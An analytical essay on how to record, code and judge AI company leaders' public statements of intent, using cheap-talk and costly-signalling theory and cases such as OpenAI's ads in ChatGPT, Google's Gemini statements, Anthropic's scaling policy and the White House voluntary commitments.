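# Do AI executives' statements of intent hold up? How to record, judge and weigh them

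## Why leaders' stated intentions matter and when words carry information

DT Next's *For whose sake* reports that in spring 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard "I hate ads" and called combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling". In February 2026 the company began testing ads in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

Leaders of AI companies often say in public what their companies will and will not do, for example whether they will sell advertising, publish their models, or stop work on a system that proves dangerous. Other people plan around these statements, though in most cases nothing forces the speaker to act on them. How much to believe a statement depends on what kind of statement it is and what the speaker would lose by going back on it.

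### Intentions, predictions, descriptions and commitments

A statement of intent is a public statement by a leader or company about what it will or will not do, where the outcome is largely under its control. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* on 16 January 2026 that it planned to start testing ads in the United States "in the coming weeks". A prediction is a claim about what will happen in the world, and it can fail without anyone changing course. Altman's 2024 remark that advertising was "a momentary industry", quoted by Search Engine Land, is a prediction, so he would be wrong but would not have broken a promise if the industry lasted.

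A description reports how things stand at the time of speaking. The January post contains one: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." A commitment is a statement of intent worded as a promise or rule that invites others to rely on it. The same post also contains one: "We'll always offer a way to not see ads in ChatGPT."

The line between a description, an intention and a commitment is not always clear. When the tests began in February, OpenAI listed the independence of ChatGPT's answers under the words "What will always remain true", which turned the description into a commitment. Altman's 2024 remark "I hate ads" describes his taste, which is compatible with selling them. His description of ads that year as a "last resort", reported in eWeek's *OpenAI's CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It 'Last Resort'* (2024), comes closer to an intention but rules nothing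 out. Some listeners still understood the remarks as a firmer statement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) compared them with the January announcement and concluded that the company "appears to have reversed course".

### Who relies on them

Forecasters who estimate how fast AI will advance must judge whether the leading companies will choose to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). A forecaster who wrongly assumes such a slowdown has to move every later date in the timeline.

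If companies say they will test their models and limit dangerous ones, a legislature may reasonably put off a law. If they don't, it cannot get the lost sessions back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

Investors who rely on a stated intention that doesn't hold up can misprice the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) called the January announcement "a major shift" and described it as part of a push to diversify revenue ahead of a possible share sale. Anyone who had valued ChatGPT as a business without advertising had misjudged its sources of income, though the change may have been good news for them.

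Employees put in years of work. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping far more capable AI under human control, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that management had no intention of giving the team the promised resources.

### When words alone inform

All four groups face the same difficulty, which is that a speaker can state an intention without meaning it. The statement is informative only to the extent that speakers who mean it are more likely to make it than speakers who don't. Forecasters measure this with a likelihood ratio.

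Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives the standard analysis. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' interests, the finer the division can be. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when their interests are identical, but when their interests are directly opposed the messages are "babbling", which the receiver does best to ignore.

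A worked case shows how quickly the content drains away. Suppose a company's true readiness to pause dangerous work is a number between 0 and 1, every value being equally likely. A legislator wants to trust the company to exactly that degree. The company wants slightly more trust than it deserves, by an amount *b*, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred outcome. The company can then sustain at most *N* different messages, where *N* is the largest whole number satisfying

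$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

If *b* is 0.1, companies can credibly send only two messages, in effect "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A company at 0.3 wants the legislator to treat it as a 0.4. Since 0.4 is midway between the average of the lower group (0.15) and the average of the upper group (0.65), the company has no reason to prefer either message. Any finer scale would tempt companies to overstate their number. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the legislator learns nothing from the messages, even though the two sides' wishes are still fairly close.

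Statements that are easy to make and don't bind the speaker can still be informative. When OpenAI announced that ads were coming within weeks, it had no obvious reason to mislead its users or prospective advertisers, and the tests began 24 days later. A statement about restraint deserves less trust on its wording alone when it is made to people who might otherwise impose restraint by law.

People also depart from the theory. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which senders told the truth more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than they would in the most informative equilibrium. I would not rely heavily on this for chief executives, but it suggests two opposite corrections: speakers may be somewhat more honest than pure self-interest implies, and audiences may be somewhat too trusting.

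### Costs that make words believable

Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets explains how an action can carry information when it takes some people more effort than others. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see schooling. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. Measured in the same units as wages, *y* units of schooling take *y* of effort for the less able group and *y*/2 for the abler group. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, so that schooling raises a worker's wage by 1. If *y* is between 1 and 2, the raise is worth the effort only for the abler group, so schooling identifies them even if it teaches them nothing.

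A statement carries information when it is harder to make falsely than truthfully. A costly signal, in the strict sense, is a statement or act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* applies this idea to generative AI: when software lets everybody produce an expert-sounding application, applications no longer distinguish the experts. A company's safety pledge has the same weakness if a careless company can publish it as easily as a careful one.

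Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* appeared in 1960, proposed that states could make their commitments believable by tying their own hands, according to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025). For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it makes its promise not to retreat believable, because it no longer can. An AI company does something similar when it publishes a model's trained parameters, since it cannot recall the copies, but this binds it only for that model and not for the next one. Reiter counters that leaders mostly avoid tying their hands and prefer to leave themselves a way out. Companies often do this with an exit clause, wording such as "no current plans" that lets the speaker change course without contradicting the statement.

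Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, combined the two ideas in one model of states in a crisis. Leaders can sink costs by spending money immediately, for example on mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they face only if they renege, such as the anger of a domestic audience. Money already spent can reveal what the speaker wanted at the time, but it is gone whether or not the speaker keeps the promise, so unlike a penalty for reneging, it gives no reason to keep the promise later. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, despite a greater risk of war. He also noted as a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

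Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more types of costly signal by classifying signals separately by when the speaker bears the cost and by whether that cost depends on what the speaker does later. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Type of cost | When the speaker pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example from CSET |
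|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | None | Large investments in facilities for testing models |
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Installment | Later | None | Sustained verification; accounting for AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At the start | Offsets the cost over time | Investments in more interpretable models |

In Quek's experiments, all four types of cost made signals more credible when the costs were high. When the costs were low, only reducible costs did so, and signals with the other three types were no more credible than signals with no cost.

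The CSET study also looked at companies. Its favourable example was Anthropic, which delayed its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and read the delay as evidence of its commitment to safety. They were less impressed by the system card, a document on risks and safeguards, that OpenAI published with GPT-4. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Altman confronted her over the paper, complaining that it was too hard on OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic.

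The Claude example is suggestive, but its strength as evidence depends on how much a careless company in Anthropic's position would have lost by waiting, which outsiders did not know. Outsiders also cannot tell a delay caused by caution from one caused by an unfinished product. CSET itself warned that not all signals are intentional and that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments.

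### Sincere plans that stop being optimal

If making a statement exposes the speaker to some loss, that helps to separate sincere speakers from insincere ones, but even a sincere speaker may not want to follow through in three years. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a plan can be the best available when a policymaker announces it but no longer be the best once others have acted on it.

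One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, so the government would like people to believe it will never pay for dams. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them becomes the better choice. People foresee this and build, and the government pays. Patents pose the same problem, because a promise of patent protection encourages invention, but once the invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it.

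The mathematics is short. Let $S$ be the policymaker's objective, $\pi_2$ the later policy, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ what other people do early and late, with $X_1$ and $X_2$ describing how they respond. A policymaker who can fix the later policy in advance chooses it so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

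The last term is the value of influencing early behaviour through expectations. A policymaker who decides later leaves this term out, because the early behaviour has already happened. Kydland and Prescott stress that the later decision differs from the plan even though it takes the whole future into account.

Their argument assumes a policymaker who serves the public, whereas an AI company largely serves itself. It still applies, because it only requires that other people act on what they expect. Suppose a company promises to pause if its models become dangerous. Cautious researchers join, and legislators hold off on regulating. By the time a dangerous model arrives, the company has already received much of the benefit of its promise, and keeping it would mostly set the company back.

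### When a self-interested speaker keeps a promise

These ideas combine into one condition. A self-interested speaker keeps a promise while

$$G < pP + R,$$

where $G$ is the gain from breaking it, $p$ the chance that someone enforces it, $P$ the penalty if they do, and $R$ the loss of reputation. All four are the speaker's own estimates at the moment of decision. Sunk costs appear nowhere in it.

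In an invented example, a company that breaks a promise suffers a reputational loss of $50 million and has a one-in-ten chance of a $200 million penalty, for an expected cost of $70 million. If breaking the promise would gain it $40 million, the company keeps it. If a competitor's success raises the gain to $100 million, the company breaks it. Raising the chance of enforcement to three in ten brings the expected cost to $110 million, and the company keeps the promise again.

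Enforcement and reputation both depend on somebody noticing a broken commitment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the public had almost no way to check the commitments AI companies made to the White House. This lowers both $p$ and $R$.

The gain depends on rivals. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two evenly matched firms both pause without government intervention unless their capabilities are too far above the level that safety research can handle, in which case they race. The shared danger partly deters racing, as a penalty would, because a firm that races may cause a disaster that hurts it too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Fudenberg and Koh that pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

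Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, identify two reasons why the balance between keeping and breaking a promise may change over time. They write about whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI against other countries' survival, but both reasons also apply to companies. The first is a power shift. The technology may make the gains from breaking a promise so large that penalties that look heavy today become trivial. The second is a type shift, in which the people in charge are replaced or come to want different things. A chief executive cannot guarantee that a successor or a future board will keep a promise.

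The condition doesn't account for conscience, so it understates the chance of follow-through for leaders who will keep a promise against their own interests because they made it. It is most useful for asking how much of a promise's reliability depends on character alone.

It also has no term for honesty. A promise is a lie only if the speaker did not mean it when making it, but $G$, $p$, $P$ and $R$ can all change afterwards. A leader may promise in good faith when the gain from breaking the promise is 40, then break it when the gain is 100. An insincere leader may also keep a promise for years because nobody offers enough to break it. Leike's complaint about OpenAI was a claim about what management intended, and he was better placed than most to judge. The missing resources alone are equally consistent with managers who meant the promise but later preferred to use the resources elsewhere.

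## Recording a statement so that it can be checked later

Before anyone can judge whether a statement held, they have to establish what the speaker said, when, and what power the speaker had to carry it out. Most people who know that Sam Altman once called advertising a "last resort" learned it from articles written months or years later. The writers dated the remark anywhere from May 2024 to spring 2025, and several left out the words that softened it.

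### Finding and copying the original

The place to start is the recording, or the text as the speaker published it. Transcripts help to locate a passage, but they contain mistakes. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, for a 2024 interview, carries a warning about possible errors and links each passage to the matching moment in the video. Alphabet, Google's parent company, offers the transcript of its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) "for the convenience of investors only" and refers them to the webcast for the full recording.

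The next step is to copy the exact words, including the question and every hedge. According to SmarterX's *Sam Altman Said He 'Hates Ads.' Now They're Coming to ChatGPT*, Altman said at Harvard, "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us", yet SmarterX called his answer "unequivocal". MediaCat's *OpenAI and the allure of advertising* includes another sentence that most retellings leave out: "I'm not saying OpenAI would never consider ads". eWeek quoted him as calling the mix of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" but left out the "sort of" before it and the "to me" after it. These cuts are small, but they all make him sound firmer than he was.

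The record should give the date the person spoke. Sources date the same Harvard talk differently. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) places it in October 2024, a December 2024 MediaCat article says "last month", and Ara's *The danger of advertising in ChatGPT* (2025), published in June, says "this spring". Ara's text appears to be the essay that DT Next reprinted, translated into another language and back, with "last spring" changed to "this spring" and "uniquely unsettling" changed to "particularly disturbing", still inside quotation marks.

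Tracing the event dates the statement to 1 May 2024. DT Next's version puts Altman in the chancel of Harvard's Memorial Church. Josephy and Ravi, in *'That's the Miracle'*, covered his appearance there for the student newspaper, which took place on a Wednesday shortly before 6 May 2024. Start Here's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University* lists the recording under 1 May 2024, also a Wednesday. The October date probably comes from the video's release, since Business Insider's *This is OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's favorite question about AGI* (2024) reported on 19 October that the interview had just become public.

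The error changes the apparent timing and order of events. Tubefilter put the time between the remark and OpenAI's announcement of ads at "just over a year", but it was more than twenty months. Ara's date would also place Altman's remark after his finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Financial Times in December 2024 that advertising was a possibility, so he would seem to be overruling her.

It is best to archive a page on the day you find it. In late 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, advertised for an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app, its chatbot. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google changed "GeminiApp Ads" in the job title to "GeminiApp Monetization" after the Bureau of Investigative Journalism contacted it, but left the description as it was. An archived copy from 30 November preserves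 the earlier listing. Without that copy, a reader who found the page a week later could not have known that it had changed.

Policies need the same care, because a company can replace the text without changing the web address. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, described an October change that lets information from users' connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts influence advertising. An undated citation of "Google's privacy policy" could now refer to the version before or after that change.

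Finally, a record should name the speaker and state whether that person could decide the matter. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* corrects an earlier article that credited Dario Amodei with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model. Amodei led the team that built the model, but the policy team under Jack Clark made the decision. Google's statements about ads in Gemini came from three people. Dan Taylor, vice president of global ads, said in December 2025 that there were "no current plans" (quoted in Business Standard, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said much the same in January. In April, Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, said the company was open to the idea. Recording all three as "Google" would hide the possibility that they had different knowledge and different powers.

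### Coding how strong the wording is

With the words in hand, the recorder can place them on a five-step scale.

| Level | Wording | Example | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dislike | Altman: "I hate ads" | Almost nothing the company does |
| 2 | No current plans | Friar: "no active plans to pursue advertising" | A plan that existed when she spoke |
| 3 | Stated plan | OpenAI's plan to test ads "in the coming weeks" | No test within that time |
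| 4 | Promise | OpenAI: "We'll always offer a way to not see ads in ChatGPT" | Any period without such an option |
| 5 | Written rule | A published policy that requires a safeguard before a release | A release without the safeguard while the rule is in force |

The scale measures how far the words commit the speaker, not how likely the speaker is to follow through. A sincere dislike may predict conduct better than a careless promise. When a statement falls between two levels, I'd code it at the lower one and note why, because coding too high leads to recording reversals that never happened.

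Four other things vary independently of strength: scope, deadline, conditions and exit clauses.

A headline can easily lose a statement's scope. Taylor spoke about "the Gemini app", so the ads that Google had tested in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine, do not contradict him. Most statements also have no deadline. Tubefilter introduced one of Altman's Harvard lines with "he promised", but Altman said only that users would see OpenAI do a lot more to make the free version "much better over time". That is a stated plan (level 3), and without a deadline he could never be shown to have missed it.

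Conditions may be explicit or implied. "Last resort" implies that other sources of income must first fall short, and that OpenAI decides when they have.

Exit clauses sometimes appear far from the statements they weaken. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* opens with a notice that the company undertakes "no obligation to update any forward-looking statement", so its later silence does not reaffirm what its executives said on the call. Written rules also leave a way out, because a company can usually change its own rules. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when its chief science officer Jared Kaplan, quoted by Futurism, questioned making "unilateral commitments" while competitors pressed ahead.

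### Three statements on one sheet

The sheet below applies these fields to Altman's remark, Hassabis's answer about Gemini and a rule from the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are tiers of risk with matching safeguards. Hassabis's words come from Tech-ish's *DeepMind CEO confirms Google has no plans for ads in Gemini* (2026). The interviewer, Alex Heath, published his own account in Sources' *Google's AI boss* (2026). The rule is paraphrased here, but a working record would include its full text.

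| Field | Altman on ads | Hassabis on Gemini | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us" | "We don't have any plans to do that" | Anthropic will define ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3 |
| Date and place | 1 May 2024, Harvard | 20 January 2026, Davos | September 2023, first RSP |
| Original | Video of the talk | Heath's live interview | The 2023 policy document |
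| Authority | Chief executive | Heads the laboratory behind Gemini; others run the ad business | Company policy |
| Strength | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Scope | OpenAI | Ads in Gemini | Anthropic's models |
| Deadline | None | None | Arrival at ASL-3 |
| Condition | Other income falls short (implied) | None | A model reaches ASL-3 |
| Exit clause | "I'm not saying OpenAI would never consider ads" | Covers only the present | Anthropic can revise the policy |
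| Excludes | At most, choosing ads while better options remain | A plan that existed that day | Reaching ASL-3 with ASL-4 undefined |
| Leaves open | Ads whenever OpenAI judges them necessary | A plan made the next day | How strict the definition is; who decides that a model has reached ASL-3 |

Hassabis's answer describes Google's plans at the time he gave it, in January. A document from January or earlier could refute it, but the later job listing can't, because Google could have had no plan in January and still have had one by November 2026. Adweek had reported in December that Google was telling advertisers to expect ads in Gemini in 2026, a report that Taylor called "inaccurate", according to Search Engine Journal (2026). A recorder should file both the report and the denial with the statement, since notes from those advertiser meetings would be much better evidence of whether it was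 true than whether ads eventually appeared.

The condition in Anthropic's rule makes it hard to check, although the rule looks like the easiest of the three. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action" and said it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of releasing the model without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. One reader replied by asking whether, given that caveat, Anthropic had technically broken the commitment. The answer depends partly on who decides that a model has "reached" a level, so the sheet should name that person or body if the policy does.

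It also depends on which version of the rule applied, because Anthropic had changed the ASL-4 commitment by then. Anthropic discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version-history page, but the page itself did not explicitly highlight it. Someone who had saved the 2023 text could have found the change by comparing the two versions, without knowing about the PDF.

### When a paraphrase becomes a promise

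Within a day or so of the Davos interview, news sites were reporting Hassabis's level 2 answer as a stronger statement. 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind CEO reiterates 'no plans' for Gemini ads* has the right words in its headline, but its first sentence refers to Google's "commitment to keeping Gemini ad-free for the foreseeable future". Under the headline "No ads in Gemini", heise online reported that the assistant "will remain ad-free". After Schindler spoke in April, PhoneArena's *Remember when Google said Gemini would stay ad-free* (2026) presented his openness to ads as a retreat from a pledge that neither Taylor nor Hassabis is on record as making.

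Reporting can also broaden a statement. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* says in its headline that Altman once called "the idea" dystopian, but the article describes a narrower warning about a future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy or where to go on holiday. The headline's version of his warning covers ads kept separate from the answers, but the article's version does not clearly cover them.

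The remedy is to keep quotation and paraphrase in separate fields and to code only the quotation.

### Assurances made in private

Sometimes there is no quotation to record. In March 2024 Anthropic announced its Claude 3 models, which it said set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". Critics objected that the company had told people it would not push the frontier, the level of the most capable AI systems. Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, had come away believing that it had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen reported a similar impression from talking to Amodei.

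Others remembered the position differently. One Anthropic employee wrote that, before joining, they never had the impression that the company would stay behind the state of the art. They had understood the strategy as something looser, closer to thinking carefully about when to release models. Some critics conceded that Anthropic might not have made an explicit commitment, but argued that it had heavily implied one, and that this mattered if the company had benefited from the impression.

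Two well-informed listeners have similar recollections, which is decent evidence that Amodei said something along these lines. Their recollections can't establish whether he stated an intention, described current practice or made a promise, which would rank differently on the scale. People in the dispute were also unsure when Moskovitz's conversation took place, so Anthropic may have changed its strategy between the conversation and the launch. Its earlier delay in releasing Claude makes the impression understandable, but that delay didn't commit it to holding back again.

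The record should therefore say that Moskovitz believed Anthropic had made a commitment, name him as the source, and leave the strength of the wording blank. This entry should not count as a broken promise. An employee or investor who relied on such an assurance can learn from the blank that they should have asked for the words in writing.

### Choosing statements without choosing the outcome

Even perfect records are misleading if they cover mostly famous reversals. Suppose companies made 200 checkable statements, kept 160 and broke 40. Journalists write about half of the broken ones but only one in twenty of the kept ones. A list compiled from their articles would contain 20 broken statements and 8 kept ones, suggesting that companies broke 71% of their statements when they actually broke 20%.

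In general, if $B$ and $K$ are the numbers of broken and kept statements, and $s_B$ and $s_K$ are the chances that each kind gets onto the list, then

$$\frac{\text{broken on the list}}{\text{kept on the list}}=\frac{B}{K}\cdot\frac{s_B}{s_K}.$$

In the example, the last fraction is 10. Collecting more articles of the same kind doesn't change it, so a longer list is no more accurate.

A researcher can avoid this by choosing the material before looking at any outcomes. They might take every Alphabet earnings call over two years, including the *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) on which Schindler discussed Gemini, and every interview of a chosen set of executives in one archive. CEO Interviews' *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), for example, divides a 57-minute conversation into 113 segments. The researcher then lists every forward-looking statement whose outcome the company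 largely controls, and takes a random sample if the list is too long. Ideally, a second person codes the wording without knowing what happened next, because it is hard to read "last resort" neutrally when you know that the ads arrived.

A record should link repetitions of the same statement. Hassabis gave his "no plans" answer to both Heath and Axios in the same week. Counting these as separate statements would give one decision double weight.

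No set of sources is neutral. Only listed companies hold earnings calls, where executives talk mostly about revenue, while interviews cover whatever interests the host. A rate calculated from either source applies only to statements made in that setting. But a full list of statements includes remarks that someone collecting only reversals would skip. In March 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot*, Altman said of advertising, "I'm not going to say what we will and will never do", explaining that he did not know. This explicit refusal to commit came ten months before OpenAI announced its ads, and it belongs in the file with the "last resort" remark.

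## Judging whether a statement held

Once a statement is fully recorded, one of seven verdicts will usually describe its outcome. "Kept" and "broken" alone are not enough, because a company may deliver after its deadline or withdraw a promise before anyone can test it.

### The verdicts and their tests

| Verdict | Test |
|---|---|
| Kept | The speaker did what the words require, on time |
| Kept late | The speaker did it after the deadline |
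| Kept in letter only | The conduct fits the words but defeats a purpose that the statement itself names |
| Openly revised before it was tested | The speaker told the people relying on it about the change before the deadline or condition arrived |
| Silently lapsed | The speaker dropped it without telling them, but no act or missed deadline clearly contradicts the words |
| Broken | The speaker acted against the words while they were in force, or let the deadline pass without acting |
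| Not yet tested | The deadline or condition has not arrived |

Each verdict needs a date because it can change. A promise judged "broken" the day after its deadline becomes "kept late" if the speaker delivers a month later. The verdict on OpenAI's plan to start testing ads within weeks is "kept", but its promise to always offer a way to avoid ads has no end date, so the best possible verdict is "kept so far".

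"Kept in letter only" is the easiest verdict to abuse, because a hostile coder can always think of a purpose that the company failed to serve. The purpose therefore has to appear in the statement itself. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors". Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported a year later that the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met this commitment but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. "Kept in letter only" is a fair verdict here because the commitment names unsafe behaviour.

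"Revised" and "broken" need to be separate categories because advance notice gives people who relied on a promise time to respond. If a company announces in March that it will drop a safeguard in June, an employee can resign and a legislator can introduce a bill before the change takes effect. They lose that chance if they find out afterwards. Treating every revision as a breach would also punish companies for correcting rules that turned out badly, and they could most easily avoid that by promising nothing.

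But a revision can come too late to protect anyone. If a company withdraws a rule one week before it would have stopped a release, the company has had the benefit of the promise without being bound by it. The coder should therefore record how long before the test the revision came and how easily people could learn of it. Anthropic's change to the ASL-4 commitment, which it explained in a linked PDF, only narrowly counts as open.

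An untested promise does not count as kept, because nobody has yet seen what the company does when keeping it is against its interests. Suppose a company has made 40 promises. It kept 10, kept 2 late and 2 in letter only, revised 6, let 3 lapse and broke 2. The other 15 are untested. The company can truthfully say it has broken only 5% of its promises, but it kept 40% of the 25 that are no longer pending in full and on time. Counting the untested promises as kept would raise that figure to 62.5%.

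The untested promises are also unlikely to resemble the tested ones. A promise to publish a report comes due within months and is easy to keep, but a promise to stop work on a dangerous model comes due when there is the most to gain from breaking it. A good record on the first kind is therefore only weak evidence that the second kind will be kept.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani applied a simpler test to a set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Seven companies made the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments didn't define what would count as meeting them, so the researchers drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording.

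They then searched for evidence in documents the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and all four discussed the disagreements. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. For example, only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

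The average score was 52% according to the abstract and 53.3% according to the results section. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last with 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
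| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its dangers) | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outside reports of weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run the model, depend on how Palantir is counted. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default because it is not a frontier developer, while the abstract counts it among the 11 companies that scored 0%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each.

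The score for watermarking has the same problem on a larger scale. Many companies got all four points because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to do. This report would class their promises as untested. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still the highest for any commitment. Without the points awarded by default, Palantir's score falls from 47% to 30%, but Anthropic's falls only from 80% to 77%.

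The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments better fit the first group's business practices, since both groups had more than 15 months before scoring. Apple, which signed later, had only about five. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. This is nearly the same finding, because the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored 37%. Membership helped companies earn two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a forum that shares information on risks, but this can explain only a small part of the gap.

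### What a score from public documents measures

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have done what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights. A score can also be too high, since a company can describe a security programme that barely exists.

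Let $q$ be the share of companies that really do what an indicator asks, $d$ the chance that such a company publishes enough to prove it, and $f$ the chance that a company which doesn't do it still publishes something convincing. The expected score is then

$$qd+(1-q)f.$$

An average score of 17% is not enough to determine how many companies secure their weights. The average would be 17% if 17% of companies secured their weights, all of them documented it, and no others appeared to. It would also be 17% if 80% secured their weights, a fifth of those documented it, and one in twenty of the rest looked secure on paper.

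Public documents also leave room for judgement. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got both points for rewarding outside reports because they judged that its programme covered problems with its models. Transformer, citing the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had reported that the programme excluded such problems. The document that Wang and colleagues cite for OpenAI dates from 2023, so a later change to the programme doesn't obviously explain the difference.

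Before judging whether a company kept a commitment, a coder also has to decide whether the commitment applied to it. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model released by then. A strict coder would mark a company that never built such a model as untested on most of the list. Wang and colleagues instead scored each company's flagship model, which gives more usable results but holds some companies to a slightly wider promise than they signed.

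### Other scorers and their interests

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents but also from journalism and a survey it sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, the results were:

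| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

These grades measure how carefully a company behaves, not whether it did what it said. A company that promised nothing and did nothing can get the same F as one that promised a great deal and broke its word. The Index does take some promises into account, for instance when it faults four companies for weakening their pledges to pause, but nobody could calculate a rate of kept promises from the grades.

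The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the table. Answering is one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. More careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Readers can't separate these explanations using the grades. The distinction matters for xAI, which failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth place to seventh.

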